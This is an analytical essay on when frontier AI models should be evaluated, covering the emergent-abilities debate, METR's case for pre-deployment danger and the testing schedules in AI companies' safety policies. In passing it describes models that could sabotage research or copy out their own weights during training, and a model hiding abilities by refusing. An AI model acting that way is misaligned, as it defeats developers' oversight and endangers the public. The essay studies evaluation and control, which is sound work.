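The LLaMA leak is weak evidence that danger begins before release, because Meta had already released the model in the relevant sense by giving the weights to people outside the company. Testing the model before sending the weights to the first researcher would have been early enough. The leak does show that sharing weights with selected people under contract can amount to publishing them, so a company should finish its release tests before it shares weights with anyone.

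Anderljung and colleagues list the leak among five cases to show how quickly AI abilities spread. None of the five involves the theft of an unreleased model. In the other four, the developer published its own model or other researchers built something comparable. In one of these, a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. The imitation fell short of ChatGPT, but the low cost shows how much someone who already has a model's weights can save.

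### METR's statement of January 2025

METR, formerly ARC Evals, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025, that release tests were not enough. Companies' safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR, had concentrated on those tests.

METR explained the appeal of testing before release by comparing AI to ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the main danger is to buyers. The same approach makes sense for AI if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a company that owns or uses a powerful model can also endanger people who have never bought or used it. METR thought powerful AI should face rules more like those for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before they are used.

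Testing a model only before release does little to prevent its theft. It cannot prevent misuse by staff if they use the model before it is tested, and METR also said that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Such testing comes too late to catch a model that sabotages research or copies out its own weights during training or earlier internal use.

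METR also compared how easily a company can reverse each step. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the company can stop customers from misusing it by closing public access, provided it has not published the weights. It can also end internal use. But stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist, so METR considered training much less reversible than internal use or release. Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion that a developer might delete a model fits this reasoning, although a company that has paid for the training run would be reluctant to do so.

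METR wanted companies to keep release tests, which it thought were probably necessary and could prevent many harms. It also wanted them to test earlier, forecast better and tell the public more about what they were doing.

### Timing and abruptness

The argument about timing is separate from the argument about emergence, although critics of release tests often make both. Abilities may grow smoothly or abruptly, and in either case harm may be possible before release or only after it. The table shows what tests can do in each of these four cases, assuming they detect every dangerous ability the model already has.

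| | Harm possible only after release | Harm possible earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Abilities grow smoothly** | A release test is in time. Earlier tests help with planning but are not essential. | A release test is too late. Earlier tests can give warning before the ability becomes dangerous. |
| **Abilities grow abruptly** | A release test is in time, and is more important because smaller models give no warning. | A release test is too late. Earlier tests may also miss the ability until after it has appeared. |

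Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days, then uses it internally, and runs a release test on day 160. A model becomes dangerous when it scores 50 out of 100 on a test that the company also runs every 20 days during training. These numbers are invented.

If the score rises by one point a day, the tests on days 20 and 40 give scores of 20 and 40. The company can then predict that the model will reach 50 around day 50, which leaves ten days to tighten security or pause the run. If the score instead stays at 0 until day 45 and then jumps to 60, the first two tests both give 0, and the test on day 60 finds the dangerous ability 15 days after it appeared.

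The release test comes 110 days too late if growth is smooth and 115 days too late if it is abrupt. Someone could have stolen the model at any time during that delay, and for most of it the company's own staff could have misused the model. So even someone who thinks emergent abilities are an illusion created by how tests are scored has reason to want earlier tests, if harm can come before release.

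Whether those earlier tests are enough depends on how abruptly capabilities grow. If growth is smooth, the company can extrapolate from one test to the next and act before the model becomes dangerous, but after an abrupt jump it may not learn of the danger until after it has begun. Testing more often shortens this delay but cannot eliminate it, so the company would also need precautions that don't depend on a bad test result, such as strong security from the start of the training run. Earlier tests are still useful, because a delay of 15 days is much better than one of 115.

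Emergence alone does not show that release tests come too late (see the left-hand column of the table). That conclusion requires at least one of the three routes to harm.

### Release exposes a model to far more people

Defenders of release tests can accept that some harm is possible earlier and still argue that most of the danger comes with release. Shevlane and colleagues, who wanted tests at every stage, wrote that release greatly increases a model's exposure to the outside world, and therefore its possible risk. Suppose, again with an invented number, that one person in a million would use a model to attack others. On average, a company with 5,000 staff would employ 0.005 such people, and a product with 100 million users would have 100. A company with enough evaluators for only one thorough test therefore has a reason to run it before release.

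The argument is strongest for misuse by customers, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons, which METR also gives as the harms that release tests can prevent. It is weaker for insiders, who may have versions without safeguards and access to systems that no customer can reach. It is also weaker for theft, because someone who goes to the trouble of stealing a model probably has a use for it and can remove its safeguards afterwards. If the danger is that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, the number of users matters less than what the model can reach, which may be more inside the company than outside.

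METR acknowledges that secrecy gives an unreleased model some protection, since few people will try to steal a model they do not know exists. But METR also objects that secrecy exposes the public to a risk without its knowledge or consent. Secrecy also does not protect the model from a company's own staff, who know about it from the start.

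## The case that the jumps come from the choice of metric

The claim that nobody can forecast a model's abilities relies on graphs in which models score near zero, or no better than guessing, until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023), by the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that the models in many of these graphs may have improved steadily, and that the way researchers scored the answers made this progress look like a jump.

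They split emergence into two properties. Sharpness means an ability seems to appear almost at once, and unpredictability means nobody could have foreseen the model size at which it would appear. They argued that both can disappear if researchers keep a model's answers the same and change only the scoring. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university's institute for AI research, Schaeffer was a second-year graduate student when he began to suspect this. During a lecture on emergent abilities, he noticed that many of the examples came from a few particular ways of scoring. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award.

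### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the same kind of scaling law that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss. They suppose that, within a family of models, the loss per token on a task falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c and α are constants, and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives p, the chance that the model gets one token right:

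p = e^(−loss)

As the models grow, the loss shrinks towards zero and p rises gradually towards 1, with no jump at any size.

Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the researcher uses exact match, an all-or-nothing metric that gives credit only if every token is right. If the chance of getting one token right does not depend on the others, the chance of getting them all right is p multiplied by itself L times:

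exact match ≈ p^L

A partial-credit metric behaves differently. Token edit distance counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On average this is about the number of wrong tokens:

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table works this out for an answer of five tokens. The model sizes assume that α is −0.5, an invented value.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Chance of one correct token, p | Exact match, p^5 | Average edit distance, 5 × (1 − p) |
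|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 29 | 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 131 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 551 | 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the two smallest models, the average number of mistakes falls from 3.5 to 2.5, but exact match barely improves. At the next size up, exact match rises from 3% to 33%, and a researcher who looks only at that column would think a new ability had appeared. The effect is stronger for longer answers. When p is 0.8, a model gets a one-token answer right 80% of the time and a ten-token answer right 11% of the time.

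Small test sets make the jumps look sharper. The smallest model in the table gets about one answer in 411 right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of getting none right, so a researcher will probably record zero and conclude that it cannot do the task. With 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one correct answer is 91%. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After two flips, the only possible estimates are 0, one half and 1. They say apparent jumps also come from having too few large models to show what happens between one size and the next, as with Gopher.

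Multiple-choice questions have no partly correct answers, but their usual score can also jump when a model's probabilities change only slightly. It gives 1 if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. The score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. A test averages many questions, so its overall score will jump if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many of them at about the same model size.

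The derivation shows that steady progress could have produced the published graphs, but not that it did. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law only for illustration, and they acknowledge that their assumption of independent tokens is false. When adding numbers, for example, one failure to carry can spoil several digits. They defend the approximation because its curves look like the published ones, and they then tested its predictions in three ways.

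### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

The researchers began with GPT-3 because some of the best-known examples of emergence had come from it and outsiders could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

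If the derivation was right, edit distance should improve smoothly on the same answers that produced a jump under exact match. A larger test should show that small models score above chance even under exact match. Each extra digit in the answer should also lower the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and increase the edit distance by a roughly constant amount.

The results fitted this explanation. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more questions and found that every model, even the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks.

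The finding about test size matters most for anyone who wants warning of an ability, because the warning was present even in the all-or-nothing score, but earlier researchers had asked too few questions to see it. The evidence for smoothness is weaker because it comes from four sizes of model, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Performance could have risen quickly somewhere in that gap under any metric.

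The same reasoning applies roughly to the result that Ganguli and colleagues made famous, in which GPT-3's score on three-digit sums went from under 1% to 8% and then 80%. If each answer is three tokens long and the errors are independent, those scores correspond to a chance p of getting each token right of less than 0.22, then 0.43 and 0.93. The rise is much less dramatic in these terms, but p still about doubles between the small versions and the one with 13 billion parameters, so a smooth improvement can still be fast.

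### Jumps sorted by metric

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query other companies' models at the time, so they used published results on BIG-Bench, whose tasks Wei and colleagues had also sorted. They reasoned that emergence should appear under every reasonable metric if it is a property of a model attempting a task, but mostly under a few metrics if it comes from the choice of metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" looked for possible jumps using an emergence score devised by BIG-Bench's creators. The score is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical step from one model to the next. Four models scoring 1%, 2%, 3% and 51% have an emergence score of 50, because the typical step is one point. Scores of 1%, 18%, 34% and 51% cover the same range but give about 3.

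At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because the score can only suggest emergence, the researchers also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had compiled by hand. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under two, exact match and the multiple-choice score.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a metric used on most tasks will account for most of the jumps even if it causes none. Better evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and tasks that show a jump under some metrics show no sign of emergence under the others. The researchers also rescored the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, which BIG-Bench had made available. When they replaced the usual score with the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA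 had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared.

They could not do this for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private. That is a large gap, since the jumps on Word in Context and on most of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues called emergent were found in PaLM.

### Jumps made on purpose

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one in a field where nobody has seen one. Schaeffer and colleagues chose computer vision to test this because, as far as they knew, no one had reported abrupt gains in vision models.

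The researchers trained a family of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a metric that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the same networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly as their size increased.

The researchers ran a similar test on transformers, the design behind most language models, trained to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network got every character in a short sequence right, the curve resembled GPT-3's published jump on the MMLU exam. An older kind of vision network showed the same pattern with handwritten digits.

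These experiments confirm that a metric can make a smoothly improving network appear to jump in ability, and that this also happens outside language. They do not establish whether a given jump in a language model has the same cause, because a model that changed abruptly could also produce a curve of the same shape.

### What the researchers concede

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported appear to be mirages, but they write that they are not claiming language models "cannot display emergent abilities". They also grant that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model, and that people's judgement might be all-or-nothing, though they knew of no study that had measured this.

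*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* softened its claim before conference publication. The April 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the final version called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss two explanations under which emergence is real. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed that loss follows one power law up to a certain size and a different one beyond it, so the rate of progress changes at that size. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that language consists of many separate skills, which networks learn one by one as they grow. A network could then do a task that needs several skills only once it had learned all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a break in the power law could cause some jumps while metrics cause others,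 and they call the separate-skills idea very interesting.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few will show a jump by chance. It lists about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, and puts the total at about a million combinations, although those figures multiply to 88,000. Either total is large enough for the warning to hold.

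### How people read it as reassurance

The reception was less cautious. A widely publicised open letter had just called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments, partly because of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". In Stanford HAI's article, published on 8 May 2023, Katharine Miller wrote that the new research might let people set that concern aside. Schaeffer told her that artificial general intelligence could still have huge consequences, but "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Koyejo called the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

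Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, drew the broadest conclusion in his letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He compared exact match to a combination lock with ten digits. If the chance of getting each digit right improves gradually, the chance of getting all ten right appears to jump. He expected an AI's ability to deceive people to grow gradually, as a child's does. He was confident that developers who kept red-teaming and monitoring their systems would have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

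The argument also reached the US Congress. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the House Science Committee wrote that the 2022 paper on emergence had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" as a result of the new research.

These conclusions go further than the experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues found a smooth measure for arithmetic after everyone knew where the jump was. To predict a dangerous ability, someone would have to pick the right measure beforehand and apply it to smaller models or earlier checkpoints. Ng allows for this by making his confidence depend on continued monitoring, but his lock example fits poorly with the rest of his case. Someone who tracked the number of correct digits would have had warning, but nine correct digits do not open the lock, so it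 would still have gone from shut to open in a single step.

### What Wei and colleagues had already checked

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make a series of small improvements look like emergence, and then examined the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks that seemed emergent in LaMDA. The model had to write an answer on three of the tasks (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words) and choose among options on the other three.

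The loss fell on all six tasks, even among models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, whose scores were close to chance. This suggests that small models were getting better at the tasks while their scores stayed flat.

That result supports the sceptics, but its details support them less. On the three written tasks, the loss curve had a bend, which Wei and colleagues called an "elbow", at the model size where the score jumped. The smooth measure therefore also changed pace there, as it would if the power law broke at that size.

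On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the correct option fell as models grew, but so did the loss on the wrong options. This could be because the larger models gave less extreme probabilities. For example, a small model that answers two-option questions with 99% confidence and is right half the time would have an average loss of about 2.3. A larger model that always puts 50% on each option would have a loss of about 0.7, although it is only guessing. The average Brier score would also improve, from 0.49 to 0.25.

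A smooth gain in Brier score could mean that the models were becoming less overconfident without getting better at the task, which weakens the LaMDA rescoring as evidence that the jumps come from the choice of metric. In the data that Wei and colleagues plotted, the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at a certain model size, where the scores also rose substantially. One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

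Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that two of these metrics are themselves sharp. BLEU, for instance, checks how many sequences of one, two, three and four words match a reference answer, and the whole score is zero if any of the four lengths has no matches. The phrase "hello there general" therefore scores zero even against an identical answer, because it has only three words. In their simulations, a version of the other metric, ROUGE, also fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. They don't offer a similar explanation for a third metric, BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate the answer.

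### The replies of 2023

Wei replied to the sceptics on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric but thought that this did little to reduce the importance of emergence. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. He argued that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would do little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary.

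He agreed that a smooth surrogate measure would be very significant if it could predict the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. To show this, he said, researchers would have to use the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict a large model's loss, and convert that prediction into an exact-match score, before testing the large model. His own team had not been able to do this with its measurements of loss.

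Wei also responded to the objection that any curve would look smooth with enough models along it. He granted that a model with 1,000,001 parameters would not be much better than one with a million, but developers do not build models so close in size. Each PaLM model is about eight times as large as the one before. Some behaviour, such as GPT-4's loss, could be predicted from far smaller models, but other behaviour could not be predicted even from models trained with half as much computation.

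His strongest examples are tasks on which models get worse as they grow and then suddenly improve, as GPT-4 did on Hindsight Neglect. The derivation cannot produce this pattern from a smoothly improving model, because if p rises with size, so does p^L. A falling score therefore means that the model was getting worse at the task.

Anderljung and colleagues replied in an appendix to their white paper that they did not think the sceptics had comprehensively disproved emergence. Their first reason was that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter; for example, people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes.

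Their second reason was that even if some smooth measure would predict the outcome, forecasters may not know in advance which one, and different choices lead to different predictions. They asked whether a wrong answer to a mathematical question is better if it is numerically close or if it results from a single wrong operation. Suppose the question is 12 × 13, whose answer is 156. A reply of 149 is off by only 7 but has two wrong digits. A reply of 956 has one wrong digit but is off by 800. A reply of 25 is not the best on either count, but its only mistake is adding instead of multiplying. A family of models could improve steadily by one of these reasonable standards while not improving by another.

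Of the two reasons, the lack of a known surrogate is the more serious problem for forecasting, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not solve it. Exact match could be the metric that matters and still be predictable, just as a company could care only about crashes and still forecast them from near misses. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the same objection about surrogates to Quanta Magazine, saying that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities were still unpredictable. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic objected that some jumps remain even on one-step tasks and continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that later experiments have also smoothed out some jumps but not others.

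The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the derivation and used it to argue that surprises would continue. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, take many steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest. Researchers may not know how to divide such a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. Barak concluded that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which new tasks the model could do.

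If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, it finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. A forecaster who is wrong by one percentage point about the steps can therefore be wrong by about 25 points about the task, even if progress on the steps is smooth.

For dangerous abilities, the steps may be hard to define. CSET gives the example of a RAND experiment on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans, and the models did not seem to help. CSET thought a smooth measure might predict the scale at which a future model would help significantly, but would not be straightforward to develop. Even designing and running the trials took until almost a year after GPT-4's release.

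## The case for testing earlier and more often

Defenders of evaluation can accept both objections to testing only before release and still rely on tests, provided they start earlier and test more often. Shevlane and colleagues proposed this in May 2023 but left open how far apart the tests should be.

In a statement on the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Anthropic wrote that developers needed to monitor emerging risks frequently and have a protocol for responding to them. The company already had a policy of testing for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". If it found them, it would not release the model or train a more powerful one until it had certain safeguards in place.

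### Anthropic's first schedule

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, after taking advice from ARC Evals. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its latest model, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to survive and copy itself.

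At each level, Anthropic had to have deployment measures ready before anyone inside or outside the company used the model. It had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft, ready before it trained such a model. In the policy, Anthropic justified the containment requirement by citing risks that come "from merely possessing a powerful AI model". Sixteen months later, METR made much the same argument against relying on release tests.

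A company can apply a rule during training only if it knows at that point which level the model has reached. Anthropic therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run. It defined effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, and planned to estimate it from measures such as loss. Suppose a new method needs half as much computation as the old one to reach a given loss. If the company uses the new method for a run with twice the computation of its last one, effective compute has risen fourfold and a test is due.

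A model can also improve after training, as GPT-3 did when researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting. The policy therefore also required a test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning, tools and similar methods.

The schedule also included a safety margin. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at slightly lower abilities than the ones it feared, and aimed for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. The gap had to be larger than the interval between tests, which was a fourfold increase. Suppose a model scores just below the warning level at one test. By the next test its effective compute has quadrupled, and it can grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model reaches the dangerous level. If the run uses compute at a steady rate and the second test starts on day 60, the model reaches that level on day 90 at the earliest, so training can continue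 for those 30 days while the evaluators finish their work.

If a test gave a warning and Anthropic already had the next level's containment measures, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

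Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only to inform its managers. This limited use of forecasts fits the evidence on emergence reasonably well, since a wrong forecast does less damage if a test soon follows.

However, tests spaced at equal multiples of effective compute get further apart in time as a training run goes on. Suppose a 100-day run will use 16 times as much effective compute as the last model the company tested. If effective compute grows at a steady rate and the company tests at every fourfold increase, the tests fall on days 25 and 100. In the 75 days between them, the model is more capable, and more worth stealing, than at any earlier time. If the company tests at every doubling, the tests fall on about days 13, 25, 50 and 100, and the last gap is still 50 days.

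### Smooth progress between two tests

OpenAI committed to testing at least every time effective compute doubled in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It said it would test versions of the model fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, and score the model both with and without its safeguards. Google DeepMind aimed, in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that they typically scheduled tests during training, before release and after release.

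Whether any of these intervals is short enough depends on how much a model can improve within one. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins the whole attempt. At the latest test, a model gets each step wrong 20% of the time, and every doubling of effective compute halves that rate. The model's current chance of completing the task is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%.

The table shows what evaluators would find at the next test under each company's first policy. The last column assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, through a threefold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this figure as an illustration.

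| First policy | Interval in effective compute | Error per step at the next test | Success on the whole task | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 10% | 12% | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 5% | 36% | 7.6 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3.3% | 51% | 9.8 months |

Under the fourfold rule, the model's success rate on the task rises from about 1 in 87 attempts to more than 1 in 3. No single step has improved abruptly, but a company that expected the next score to be slightly above 1% would be badly surprised.

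Suppose the company considers the model dangerous once it succeeds half the time, which happens when effective compute has risen about 5.9-fold. If the company tests at every doubling, it gets scores of 12%, 36% and 60%, and discovers the danger when effective compute is about a third above the dangerous level. If it tests at every fourfold increase, it gets 36% and then 78%, and discovers the danger when effective compute is 2.7 times the dangerous level.

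A safety margin could prevent this, but it would be hard to apply. In the example, a sixfold margin puts the warning at about the first test, where the model succeeds 1% of the time. The company would have to treat one success in a hundred attempts as an alarm, and it might not see one, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all hundred.

If evaluators score individual steps, the warning is much easier to see, because the model already gets 80% of the steps right. A schedule with a wide margin therefore needs the kind of gradual measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic. But as Barak points out, it is difficult to divide a task into steps before any model has completed it.

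Some abilities may also change abruptly for other reasons. People who preferred OpenAI's shorter interval pointed to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which they said had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation. They inferred that an important change could happen over a threefold increase or less, and so between two of Anthropic's tests. In-context learning could emerge entirely within Google DeepMind's sixfold interval.

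### Cost

Testing more often takes more work. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 policy that evaluating a model partway through training takes effort, and that serious tests can be very slow because evaluators will probably have to fine-tune the model first. To save time, evaluators could start with a simple multiple-choice test and run the harder ones only if the model did well.

At ninefold growth a year, a company would hit the three-month limit well before effective compute had risen fourfold, so the time limit would have triggered most of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic relaxed that limit in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its policy kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments. According to the change log in the current policy, the three-month rule had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their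 methods.

Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold margin because Anthropic had concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It substituted informal estimates of how further scaling would change a model's results. This was a significant loss, since the margin had allowed the company to wait for a fourfold increase before testing again.

A company cannot always fit a thorough test into a short interval. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

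Precautions that do not depend on test results, such as monitoring, cost money too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. It also reported that tighter security for OpenAI's training and testing environments had caused significant costs and delays.

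### Weak tests and developers who judge themselves

Testing more often does not help if evaluators cannot bring out what a model can do. Anthropic's 2023 policy stated that it was not yet possible to put a true upper limit on a generative model's abilities. It warned that a model might refuse a dangerous task because of its safety training, even though it could do the task. Checkpoints are harder still to judge because they may not yet have been through the later stages of fine-tuning, and their performance may not rise in step with computation. Anthropic planned to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them and to rely on the safety margin to cover the remaining uncertainty.

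Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything that internet users will find after release. He concluded that companies should assume others will get further than their testers did, and so set lower thresholds. Repeating a test helps here only if the evaluators learn better techniques in between, which was the point of the three-month rule.

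Experience with internal use supports Mowshowitz. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This is evidence that a company learns things from use that it does not learn from tests, but OpenAI learned them only after its staff had begun using the model.

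The companies also judge themselves. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. After a warning, it could decide that a test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training. It first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, and update the policy with its board's approval. All three companies' policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, according to METR, but that is a weak constraint on a company deciding whether to pause an expensive training run.

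The conflict of interest matters more when results are unclear, as they often have been. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it could not be sure whether they had passed them. It said it had applied the stricter safeguards in those cases, which counts in its favour, although outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of the results. Anthropic also acknowledged that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

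### From a test schedule to a written case

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold interval too. It rewrote its policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, partly because the thresholds had proved ambiguous and partly because of competition. Explaining the change, the company argued that one company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more powerful models, and cited RAND's view that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

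Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind its models. It will delay developing its most capable models in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

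Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and sets no interval based on effective compute. The reports must cover all its released models and some that only its staff use. They must include an internal model if it could sabotage work or automate research, and if the resulting risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, they must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

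If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so it can start using the model well before the public learns its conclusions about the risk. The policy no longer specifies when Anthropic must test during a training run, because models still in training that nobody uses yet are outside the required scope. That makes it weaker on testing than the 2023 version, but it is stronger on disclosure, since in 2023 Anthropic promised to share results only after release and where possible.

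Under the policy, Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures. It has to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that matters to judging the risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision.

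Anthropic had already begun to replace fixed tests with argument in October 2024, when it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold. It took the idea from safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well, including training and fine-tuning.

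A safety case requires a developer to stop training unless it can show that continuing is safe, whereas a test schedule lets it continue unless a test gives a warning. If abilities really are unpredictable, the developer cannot show that its next model will be too weak to do harm, so it has to argue that its security and monitoring would work even if the model turned out to be dangerous. This makes a safety case a better answer to emergence than a test schedule, provided that someone is willing to reject a bad case.

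On 28 September 2026, after serious incidents involving its own models, OpenAI proposed a version of this for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. It doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", so emergence is a problem for safety cases as well as for pre-release tests.

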